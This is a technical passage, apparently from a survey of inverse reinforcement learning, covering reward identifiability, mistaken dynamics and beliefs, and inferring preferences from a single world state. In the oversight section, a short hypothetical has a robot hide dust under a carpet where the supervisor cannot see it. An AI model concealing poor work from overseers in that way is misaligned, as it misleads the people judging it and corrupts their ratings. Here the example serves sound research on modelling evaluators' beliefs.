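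| Reward function | a, original | b, original | a, swapped | b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Shaped | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

Before the swap, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose action a 73% of the time under either reward function. After it, they would choose action a 27% of the time under the true reward function and 99.99% of the time under the shaped one. The shaped reward includes a bonus for action a that made sense only while a led to X. A machine that copied the old policy would still choose action a 73% of the time, so planning with the wrong reward function is worse here than not inferring one at all.

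In 2018, Fu and others tested whether a learned reward function would still work after a change like this, using a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. One method they tested was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier's scores depend on how often the expert visits each state, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. Rawat and Rust report that when Fu and others disabled two of the ant's legs, the ant trained with GAIL failed completely.

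Fu and others' own method, adversarial IRL, splits the score for each move into a reward and a shaping term:

score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h is meant to capture everything that depends on the dynamics, so that g can be used as a reward in environments with different dynamics. When trained with g as its reward, the ant with two disabled legs learned a new crawling gait.

Kang shows that this split is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only under strong conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, each action's outcome must be deterministic, the possible moves must link the states closely enough, and training must reach its exact optimum. The first condition would have prevented the mistake in the swapped-destinations example, because it rules out a bonus for choosing a. If only states can carry rewards, a gap of 1 must mean that X is worth 1 more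 than Y. Rawat and Rust point out that economic applications rarely satisfy this condition, since actions usually have costs of their own. The ant experiment shows that a reward function can still work in a damaged body when its form suits the task, but the method cannot identify rewards that depend on actions.

### Watching the same person in several environments

Instead of restricting the form of the reward, an observer can watch what happens after the destinations are swapped. If the person now chooses a 27% of the time, the shaped reward function is wrong. In fact, the two observations settle the matter. Write A and B for the rewards for choosing a and b, and X and Y for the rewards at the destinations. Then

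(A + X) − (B + Y) = 1 before the swap

(A + Y) − (B + X) = −1 after it

Adding the equations gives A = B, and subtracting them gives X − Y = 1.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) turns this idea into a general theorem. In each of two environments with the same reward, the observer can express the reward in terms of that environment's policy, transition function and unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every state and action. A room with 1,000 states and 4 actions gives 4,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values, 1,000 for each environment.

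Some equations may follow from others, so having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee identification. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping, where identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent test that is easier to apply, which requires the system to have exactly 2|S| − 1 independent equations, or 1,999 in the example. An observer can check this from the transition functions and discount factors alone, before seeing any behaviour.

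The environments can even be identical if the discount factors differ. In the original version of the example, a discount factor of ½ on the destinations would reduce the gap between a and b to ½ under the true reward function, whereas the gap under the shaped one would be 5 − 2 = 3. So an observer who watches a patient person and an impatient one can separate what they want now from what they expect later, provided the two want the same things and the observer knows how patient each is.

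The theorems assume that the same reward function is at work in every environment, but Alice may care more about vases in her own home than in a hotel. They also assume that the observer knows the policies and transition functions exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating these policies and functions can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

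An observer who already has a short list of features needs much less variation. In Alice's original room, her behaviour gives the equation l − b/2 = 1 for the weights on lateness (l) and broken vases (b). If somebody moves the vase back a little, so that squeezing past breaks it only one time in four, and she then takes each route half the time, the new equation is l − b/4 = 0. Solving the two equations gives b = −4 and l = −1. Rolland and colleagues extend their test to rewards built from features, and note that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify.

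### Choosing which environments to watch

An experimenter who could design environments freely would need only a few to work out an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh consider an agent that always acts optimally and has a reward for each state. In each experiment, they pair off the states and let the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates for best state, so 10 are enough to find the best of 1,000 states, and another 10 find the worst. The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in one of the remaining states and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. One environment can test all the remaining states at once, and each test halves the interval in which a state's reward could lie. Seven tests therefore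 locate every reward to within 1% of the range, bringing the total to 27 environments.

Only the units and zero point of the rewards remain undetermined, which is harmless. Amin and Singh accept that nobody can redesign an agent's world so freely, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random, which is about the error from missing one of the smaller rewards altogether. It averaged 0.27 for a method that picked each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

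In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study experts who choose noisily and an observer who can pick only from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm first cycles through the set to estimate the reward roughly. It then collects each new demonstration in the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that after the first phase, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are in the set. Some loss may remain in an environment outside the set, however many demonstrations the observer collects, because acting well there may depend on parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

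In one test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with the mathematical guarantee caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. Some of the most useful mazes had no solution. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

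Much of the benefit can come from using more than one environment. In another test, Villin and colleagues trained on sets of ten environments that differed from each other to a similar degree, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was 0.182 for IRL in a single environment, 0.032 for cycling through all ten and 0.029 for active choice. Active choice helped more when some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual. All the experts were simulated, the environments were small and the features were known, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a person whose preferences shift from one setting to another.

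### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Observers who can't vary the environment may still be able to answer the question they care about. Kalouptsidi and others (2021) studied which predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Rawat and Rust quote the conclusion as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

The two accounts of Alice's dusty vase illustrate both halves of that phrase. They differed on the glass cover, but if someone pays her one unit of reward for every wipe, both predict that she will wipe on 36% of dusty evenings. The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, and adding the same payment to both doesn't change that difference. Because the dynamics haven't changed either, the difference still has no effect on her behaviour. The predictions do differ if she gets a better cloth that halves the effort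 of wiping. That effort is 2.09 in one account and 1.19 in the other, so she gains more from the cloth in the first, which predicts 37%, than in the second, which predicts 29%. An observer can therefore predict the effect of a known addition to the rewards without knowing the rewards themselves, but not the effect of a proportional change.

A learned reward can also transfer to an environment with different dynamics. Reward functions that fit a person's behaviour in several environments differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour in any of them. If those differences wouldn't affect behaviour in the new environment either, all the candidates predict the same behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which this holds. A reward learned from two experts then produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward itself remains uncertain.

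When the candidate reward functions disagree, a method still needs a way to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward function that fits, without knowing whether it is the right one, some guard against the worst candidate, and some aim to do well on average. They favour the third approach, which is convenient because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average across the candidates is also the one that does best under their average reward function.

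The result depends on which candidate reward functions are averaged. In the swapped-destinations example, let choosing b and reaching Y both be worth 0. Every reward function that gives c for choosing a and 1 − c for reaching X then fits the original behaviour. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, c can be anything from 0 to 1, and its average is ½. After the swap, a and b are then worth ½ each, so the average reward function favours neither. A wider range for c could make it favour a or b without any new evidence. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, a common choice, makes some policies more likely than others before the observer sees any behaviour, and they propose weights that avoid this.

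### Comparing clips of behaviour

People can also reveal preferences by watching two short clips of behaviour and choosing the better one. Researchers usually assume that people add up the reward within each clip and are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total. If so, an observer wouldn't need an environment model to interpret their choices, because everything that matters would be in the clips.

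Bradley Knox and others proposed a different model in 2022, in which people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(start) − (reward within the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the highest total that anyone could achieve from a state onwards. That depends on what the person could have done instead and on what they can still do afterwards, so it depends on the dynamics.

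Suppose Alice gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from the only door. In the first clip she takes two steps towards the door, and in the second she takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that viewers will choose each half the time. But the first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the probability of choosing a clip is proportional to exp(−regret), viewers will choose the first 98% of the time. Adding a second door two steps behind her starting point doesn't change her movements or the rewards within the clips, but the second clip now has no regret and the first has a regret of 3, so viewers will choose the second 95% of the time.

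Knox and others found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did. This matters even to an observer who isn't interested in how people judge clips. If viewers judge by regret and the observer assumes that they add up rewards, the observer will mistake each step's regret for negative reward. In the room with one door, every step towards the door has a regret of 0 and every step away from it has a regret of 2. The observer would conclude that Alice dislikes walking in that direction, and would still think so after somebody moved the door to the other side.

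## Wrong environment models and mistaken human beliefs

So far, both the observer and Alice have known how her world works. In practice, either could be wrong. An observer with a wrong environment model misjudges what Alice's actions achieve and what she gave up by choosing them. If Alice is wrong, her actions may lead to results she doesn't want, and an observer who overlooks her mistake will think she wanted them.

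### The dusty vase

Suppose Alice's vase is clean every morning. During the day she can wipe it, leave it alone or smear dust on it. Wiping and smearing each reduce her utility by 1, leaving it alone has no effect, and a dusty vase in the evening adds t. A visitor who finds the vase dusty wants to know whether Alice likes it that way (t = 2) or doesn't care (t = 0).

Dust settles by itself, so the vase will be dusty by evening unless she wipes it. But the visitor thinks a vase gets dusty only when somebody smears dust on it.

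| Action | Value if dust settles by itself | Value if dust comes only from smearing |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe | −1 | −1 |
| Leave alone | t | 0 |
| Smear | t − 1 | t − 1 |

If Alice is Boltzmann-rational and dust settles by itself, the probability of a dusty vase is

(e^t + e^(t−1)) / (e^(−1) + e^t + e^(t−1))

This is 96.5% if she likes dust and 78.8% if she doesn't care, so finding dust favours "likes dust" by only 1.22 to 1. Under the visitor's model, the only route to a dusty vase is smearing, and the probability is

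e^(t−1) / (e^(−1) + 1 + e^(t−1))

This probability is 66.5% if she likes dust and 21.2% if she doesn't care, a ratio of 3.14 to 1. Starting from even odds, the visitor becomes 76% sure that Alice likes dust, when the evidence justifies only 55%.

More evidence makes the error worse. After ten dusty evenings in a row, the correct model gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, while the visitor's model gives about 93,000 to 1. If Alice doesn't care, the vase will be dusty on 78.8% of evenings in the long run, and the value of t that best explains this under the visitor's model is about 2.63. A robot that shared the visitor's views would smear dust on her clean vase, because it would judge the result to be worth more than the effort.

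The visitor would do better to watch what Alice does during the day. If she doesn't care about dust, she leaves the vase alone on 58% of days, wipes it on 21% and smears it on 21%. Both models predict exactly these frequencies for t = 0, so the visitor would reach the right answer even with the wrong model. The visitor would also see dust on vases that nobody had touched, and could correct the model.

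### Small errors in the dynamics

The visitor has overlooked a whole process, but an observer might make a much smaller error, such as estimating a 51% chance that Alice breaks the vase by squeezing past when the true chance is 50%. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the usual models of choice, even an error this small does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is already very large. If the observer's transition function differs from the true one at all, even in a single state, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

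The cause is the freedom to redistribute reward among the possible outcomes of an action. Consider three ways of rewarding Alice for squeezing past:

| Reward if the vase survives | Reward if it breaks | Average at 50% | Average at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | −2.04 |
| 1,000 | −1,004 | −2 | −22.04 |
| −1,004 | 1,000 | −2 | 18.04 |

Alice would behave identically under all three reward functions at a 50% chance of breakage, and very differently at 51%. An observer who wrongly assumes 51% can't avoid this problem, because the reward function will eventually guide decisions in some environment, and the chance of breakage there can't be both 50% and 51%. If it isn't 50%, reward functions that produce the same behaviour in Alice can lead to different decisions there, and if it isn't 51%, the same is true of reward functions that look equivalent to the observer.

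Skalse and Abate prove the same for an error in the discount factor. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But misjudging the noise in Alice's choices is harmless, because it only rescales the rewards.

These theorems describe the worst case among all possible reward functions, and few people have rewards as large as a thousand units that depend on a coin toss. If the observer knows that Alice cares only about broken vases and lateness, and that lateness has a weight of −1, then assuming a probability of 51% instead of 50% changes the inferred weight on broken vases from −4 to −3.92. A short list of features can therefore prevent a small error in the dynamics from causing a large error in the inferred reward. Such a list would not have helped the visitor, who had the right feature, dust, but the wrong explanation for it.

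A robot that only has to perform well, without learning exactly what Alice wants, has a better guarantee. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner that acts in one environment and copies an expert who acted in another, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different car. The learner wrongly treats the demonstrations as if they came from its own environment. Compared with a learner whose expert did share its environment, it loses at most

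γ · R · d / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and R is the size of the largest reward. To find d, take each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' probabilities for every next state, and pick the largest total.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the environments differ by one percentage point in the chance of a single accident. Then d is 0.02, because one outcome becomes 0.01 more likely and another 0.01 less likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted reward ranges from −10 to 10 and the loss is at most 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the range is −100 to 100 and the limit is 198, which excludes almost no possible loss.

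This guarantee is compatible with the negative theorems because the learner doesn't need the right reward function. It looks for a policy that visits every state as often as the expert did. If rewards depend only on states, such a policy gets exactly as much reward as the expert did, whatever reward function the learner attributes to the expert. The learner then does worse than the best policy in its own environment only to the extent that the expert's environment was harder. Matching the expert's visits may be impossible, and Viano and colleagues give a test for whether the learner can do it.

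Their simplest example, adapted to Alice's room, shows how matching can go wrong. Alice puts vases on a high shelf and drops one in ten, while her robot never drops anything. A vase on the shelf is worth 1 a day from then on, and a broken one −1 a day. The robot assumes that Alice's hands are as steady as its own, so it mistakes her accidents for choices and breaks one vase in ten on purpose. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 per vase when it could have earned 9.

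As a remedy, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control for a fixed share of the time and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent has control 10% of the time, its moves account for all the broken vases, and the robot learns never to break one itself. In tests on five grid worlds, up to 20% of the expert's moves ended in a random square. The ordinary method got steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed close to the best possible. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the expert's environment had little noise. It also requires a rough idea of how different the environments are, because the moves of an opponent with too little control can't account for all the accidents.

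### When the person is mistaken

Suppose the observer is right about the world and Alice is wrong. Squeezing past breaks the vase half the time, but she thinks it does only one time in ten. With weights of −4 for a broken vase and −1 for lateness, she values squeezing past at −0.4 and walking round at −1, so she squeezes past on 65% of trips.

An observer who assumes that Alice knows the true odds will explain this behaviour with a weight of −0.8 on broken vases, a fifth of her true weight. That observer's robot will let her squeeze past without warning her. A robot that knew both the true odds and her true weight would warn her, because squeezing past is actually worth −2 to her.

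Her choices depend only on the weight multiplied by the probability she assigns to breaking the vase if she squeezes past, and that product is −0.4 here. She would behave the same way if the weight were −0.4 and she believed that squeezing past always breaks the vase, or if the weight were −40 and she believed that it does so one time in a hundred.

The observer can separate the two by watching her in a situation where her preferences are known. Suppose she plays a game with worthless vases in which each breakage gives her a reward of −10 and walking round still gives −1. If she takes each route half the time, she must think that squeezing past breaks a vase one time in ten. The observer can then use this belief to interpret what she does at home, and will find the correct weight of −4.

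Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They call a person's beliefs about the effects of actions the "internal dynamics", and assume that people choose nearly the best actions according to those beliefs. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics compare each action with what happened next, but this method has to infer what the person expected to happen, which nobody has recorded. It does this by searching for the transition probabilities that, when put into the soft Bellman equations with the known rewards, make the person's actions most probable.

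A single known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs. If the task is to reach a particular square, a person who thinks that every action leads straight there could sensibly do anything, so this belief would fit any behaviour. Tasks with different targets rule it out, because the same beliefs must explain behaviour in all of them. The paper also tries assuming that people may confuse the available actions but don't imagine impossible ones. Someone who presses "left" might expect to go down, for example, but not to jump across the grid.

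Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The users were confused about which direction each button moved them. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that they knew what the buttons did, failed to learn their rewards. The same IRL algorithm learned accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues fitted the users' beliefs on known tasks and then supplied it with those beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

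They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with computer assistance, in an order that varied between players.

The beliefs that best explained the players' actions matched a slower version of the game, as if the players underestimated gravity. The assistant used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

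These results make it plausible that mistaken beliefs caused many of the crashes, but nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier even for players with accurate beliefs. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, although people who keep crashing usually learn from it. Because the experimenters knew the players' goals throughout, the study tested how well the method infers beliefs and assists players. Only the experiments with simulated users tested how well it infers unknown rewards.

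### Separating beliefs from preferences

In the room with 1,000 states and 4 actions, Alice's policy already gave too few numbers to determine her rewards. Rawat and Rust also treat her beliefs as unknown, which adds 999 unknown probabilities for each of the 4,000 combinations of state and action, or nearly 4 million in all. This problem would remain even if Alice planned perfectly given her beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the strange planners that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

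Economists usually solve this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The economist can then estimate the probabilities from what happened and treat them as the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. In Alice's case, making this assumption produces the wrong weight of −0.8 while still fitting her behaviour perfectly.

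The opposite solution is to assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Tennis suits this approach because servers presumably want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied how players such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic choose between serving to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The relevant beliefs are about how likely each kind of serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

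Elite players have hit many thousands of serves, so they should be a good case for rational expectations. To test this, Anderson and colleagues estimated the probabilities in two ways. One estimate came from the outcomes of serves and assumed nothing about how players choose. The other came from models in which the server picks directions to win, so it reflects the beliefs that would make sense of the server's choices. The estimates differed, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that poor choices of direction came mainly from mistaken beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses. They found little sign that servers were bad at acting on their beliefs.

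These mistakes appear to reduce servers' chances of winning considerably. According to the estimates, the best sequence of serves would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. Anderson and colleagues don't advise anyone to play this way, because receivers would eventually notice the pattern.

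Even with the reward known, the inferred beliefs depended on how far ahead servers were assumed to plan. A model in which servers plan for the whole game could explain their choices only by giving them overly pessimistic beliefs, and the data nearly always rejected it. A model in which they try to win the current point fit best in most cases.

The evidence for mistaken beliefs is also disputed. If servers understood the odds and receivers responded well, all serve directions should give the same chance of winning the point. Gauriot, Page and Wooders found in 2023 that this was true in nearly 500,000 serves from 3,000 matches. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the effect of previous serves, since a player may serve or return better when the ball goes to the same place as before. They found unequal chances of winning a point for nine of ten pairs of players when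 they allowed for this effect, but for only two pairs when they ignored it.

The assumed reward may also be wrong. If some servers enjoy hitting an ace more than winning a long rally, they might knowingly give up a few points to try for aces. An analyst who assumes they care only about winning would mistake that preference for a false belief.

### When evaluators can't see everything

The same confusion can arise when people judge behaviour they only partly see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with this problem in the case of people who supervise AI systems.

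Suppose a robot sweeps Alice's floor and either puts the dust in the bin, which is worth 0 to her, or hides it under the carpet, which is worth −10. The floor looks the same either way. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance the dust is under the carpet, so she rates the result −1 whatever the robot did. An observer who knows where the dust went, and assumes that she knows too, will conclude that she doesn't care where it goes.

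An observer who models Alice's beliefs gets an equation instead. If B is the value of dust in the bin and C the value of dust under the carpet, then 0.9B + 0.1C = −1. This equation alone can't determine both values. But if the carpet looks lumpy one day, Alice thinks the dust is equally likely to be in either place, and she gives a rating of −5, the observer also has 0.5B + 0.5C = −5. Together the equations give B = 0 and C = −10. The method relies on knowing her beliefs fairly accurately. If she really thought there was a 20% chance of hidden dust on the first day, the first equation would be wrong, and so would the values of B and C.

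### Predicting agents whose beliefs are unknown

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They assume the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the system's own standard. They also assume the system is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

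In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. Two in five patients have a particular blood pressure reading. Of these patients, half recover with treatment A and all recover with treatment B. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them that reading. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose.

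Treatment B's advantage among the patients who already had the reading adds 0.2 to its overall recovery rate. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths of patients would respond to either treatment if they had that reading. The AI may believe that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse, and either belief fits everything it has observed and done. The overall advantage it believes B has could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

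The range would be narrower if the reading had been more common. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment A if more than two-thirds of patients had the reading to begin with, because B's advantage among them would then outweigh any advantage the AI might believe A has among the rest. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition of this kind for ruling out a decision. They also show that observing the AI in several environments narrows the range, provided its beliefs are correct in all of them.

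An AI's behaviour is hardest to predict when the AI learns that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI is told only that blood pressure works differently in the new hospital, no amount of data on its past behaviour can rule out any decision, because the AI might assume any change, including one that makes its usual choice the worst. Data about the new patients can help, but not always enough. If the AI learns that 90% of them have the reading, compared with 40% before, the paper's method still can't rule out either treatment.

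Relaxing the assumptions widens the range further. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients are only approximately right, B's perceived advantage in one calculation could lie anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. The AI's goal may also differ from the recovery rate that the observer measures. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the hospital's standard also count as recovered by the AI's, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two standards are related, the range is −1 to 1, as it was before the observer saw the AI treat anyone.

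## Inferring preferences from a single state of the world

Most of the methods so far need a record of what Alice does, which a household robot doesn't have on its first day. It has to infer what she cares about from the room as she left it, with an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. One state contains so little data that the inference depends mostly on the environment model and the features.

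Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a state is still informative, because Alice has been acting in the room to suit herself. They focused on wishes that people forget to mention. For example, if Alice sends her robot to the purple door, she probably won't tell it not to break anything on the way.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the inference in terms of effort. Anything that takes effort, such as keeping a vase intact in a busy room, happens under only a few reward functions, so observing it narrows down the candidates. A dusty vase reveals little, because vases get dusty without any effort and so would do so under most reward functions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a visitor who finds an elaborate house of cards and can tell at once that somebody cares about it, because someone must have stacked the cards.

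The robot can judge effort only if it knows how the world works. In the room that Shah and colleagues used, walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the robot learns nothing about whether Alice minds people walking on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that shows footprints, next to a paved path to the same place. If that carpet has no footprints, people have probably avoided it on purpose. The robot sees a clean carpet in both cases, so it needs the environment model to tell that only the second is evidence of a preference.

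Without an environment model, a robot could still look for patterns. It might notice that vases are nearly always intact and try to keep them that way. But most cliffs have no warning signs, and by the same reasoning the robot might stop people from putting them up.

### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call their method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot assumes that Alice has been acting for a fixed number of steps, that she is Boltzmann-rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · f(s). It also knows the transition probabilities T. A history τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

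p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × Π πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with the product over steps t

The robot sees only the last state, s₀. The likelihood of the weights is therefore the total probability of every history that could have produced it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), with the sum over histories τ that end in s₀

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once and the vase is intact. Either she walked round it, or she squeezed past, which breaks it half the time, and it survived. With weights of −4 for a broken vase and −1 for lateness, she walks round with probability 0.73, so the vase survives with probability 0.73 + ½ × 0.27 ≈ 0.87. If she doesn't care about vases, it survives with probability 0.27 + ½ × 0.73 ≈ 0.63. An intact vase is therefore only 1.36 times as likely if she cares about vases as if she doesn't.

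If she has crossed the room ten times, planning each trip separately, the factor grows to about 22. That is slightly more than the factor of 20 from three detours that the robot saw, even though nobody watched the ten trips.

With a complete record of Alice's behaviour, the transition probabilities cancelled when the observer compared reward functions. With a single state they don't, because they determine how much each possible history contributes to the sum. An error in the environment model therefore gives the observer both a wrong estimate of what Alice could expect from each action and wrong weights for the possible histories.

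To improve its current guess at the weights, the robot follows the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ), with the sum over histories τ

For each history, the robot works out how the weights would have to change to make that history more probable. It then averages these changes, giving each history a weight equal to its probability in light of the observed state and the current guess. For a single history, the change is

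∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ [f(sₜ) + E Fₜ₊₁(s′) − Fₜ(sₜ)], with the sum over steps t

Here Fₜ(s) is the model's expected total of each feature from state s until the robot arrives, and E is the average over the next states s′ that could follow Alice's action. The bracket compares the expected totals after the action she took with those before she chose it.

Take one trip again, and start from a guess of 0 for broken vases and −1 for lateness. Under this guess Alice squeezes past 73% of the time, so the model expects 0.37 broken vases per trip. Since the vase is intact, there is a 42% chance that she walked round and a 58% chance that she squeezed past and was lucky. Walking round leads to no broken vases, which is 0.37 fewer than expected. Squeezing past leads to half a broken vase on average, which is 0.13 more than expected. The weighted average is

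0.42 × (−0.37) + 0.58 × 0.13 ≈ −0.08

so the weight on broken vases moves down from 0.

Squeezing past a vase with a 50% chance of breaking it counts as half a broken vase, even in the history where the vase survived, because Alice could not have known that it would. Earlier methods counted what actually happened and relied on chance outcomes averaging out over many demonstrations. A robot with one observation can't rely on that, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient.

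In this example, the gradient stays negative however low the weight goes, because a stronger dislike of breakages always makes an intact vase more probable. Only the Gaussian prior on the weights keeps this weight from falling indefinitely.

Listing every history soon becomes impossible, since four actions and 20 steps already give about a trillion action sequences. RLSP instead uses dynamic programming, which reuses results for each state. One pass backwards through time computes Alice's policy and the expected feature totals. A second pass forwards computes the probability of each state and adds up the gradient. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps, but the robot still needs an entry for every possible state.

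### Tests in five small worlds

RLSP is awkward to test. The inferred reward usually rates the observed state as the best one, so a robot that maximised it would often just stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a task with an incomplete reward function and added the inferred weights to it:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to the specified reward. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods and tuned λ for each. The first method followed the specified reward alone. The second also penalized the robot whenever the features differed from those in the observed state. The third used relative reachability, a measure that Krakovna and others proposed in 2018, to penalize the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In the main tests, they gave the robot Alice's starting point.

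| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for changed features | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only if penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only if penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
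| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most short routes to Alice's door happened to cross one.

The second room adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. One feature records whether the train is broken, and there is a separate feature for each place it could be. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants. The robot with a penalty for changed features broke the train immediately, because that kept it in the same place.

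The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the specified reward is zero. Its features are the numbers of apples in baskets and on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and the robot's location. The basket was empty when Alice started and contained two apples when the robot arrived. Apples don't move into baskets by themselves, so RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket and the robot began picking. The penalties gave the other robots no reason to pick apples.

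In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two spare batteries at the start and one at the end, and the train was still running. The easy version of the task rewards both keeping the train running and reaching the purple door, while the hard version rewards only reaching the door. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from a single state, because using a battery both keeps the train running and leaves fewer batteries. Wrongly inferring that Alice disliked batteries did no harm here, but a robot that applied the same inference in a house where people need batteries for a torch might throw them out.

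RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's, and the robot broke it. Alice would have had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was almost no evidence of her preferences. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

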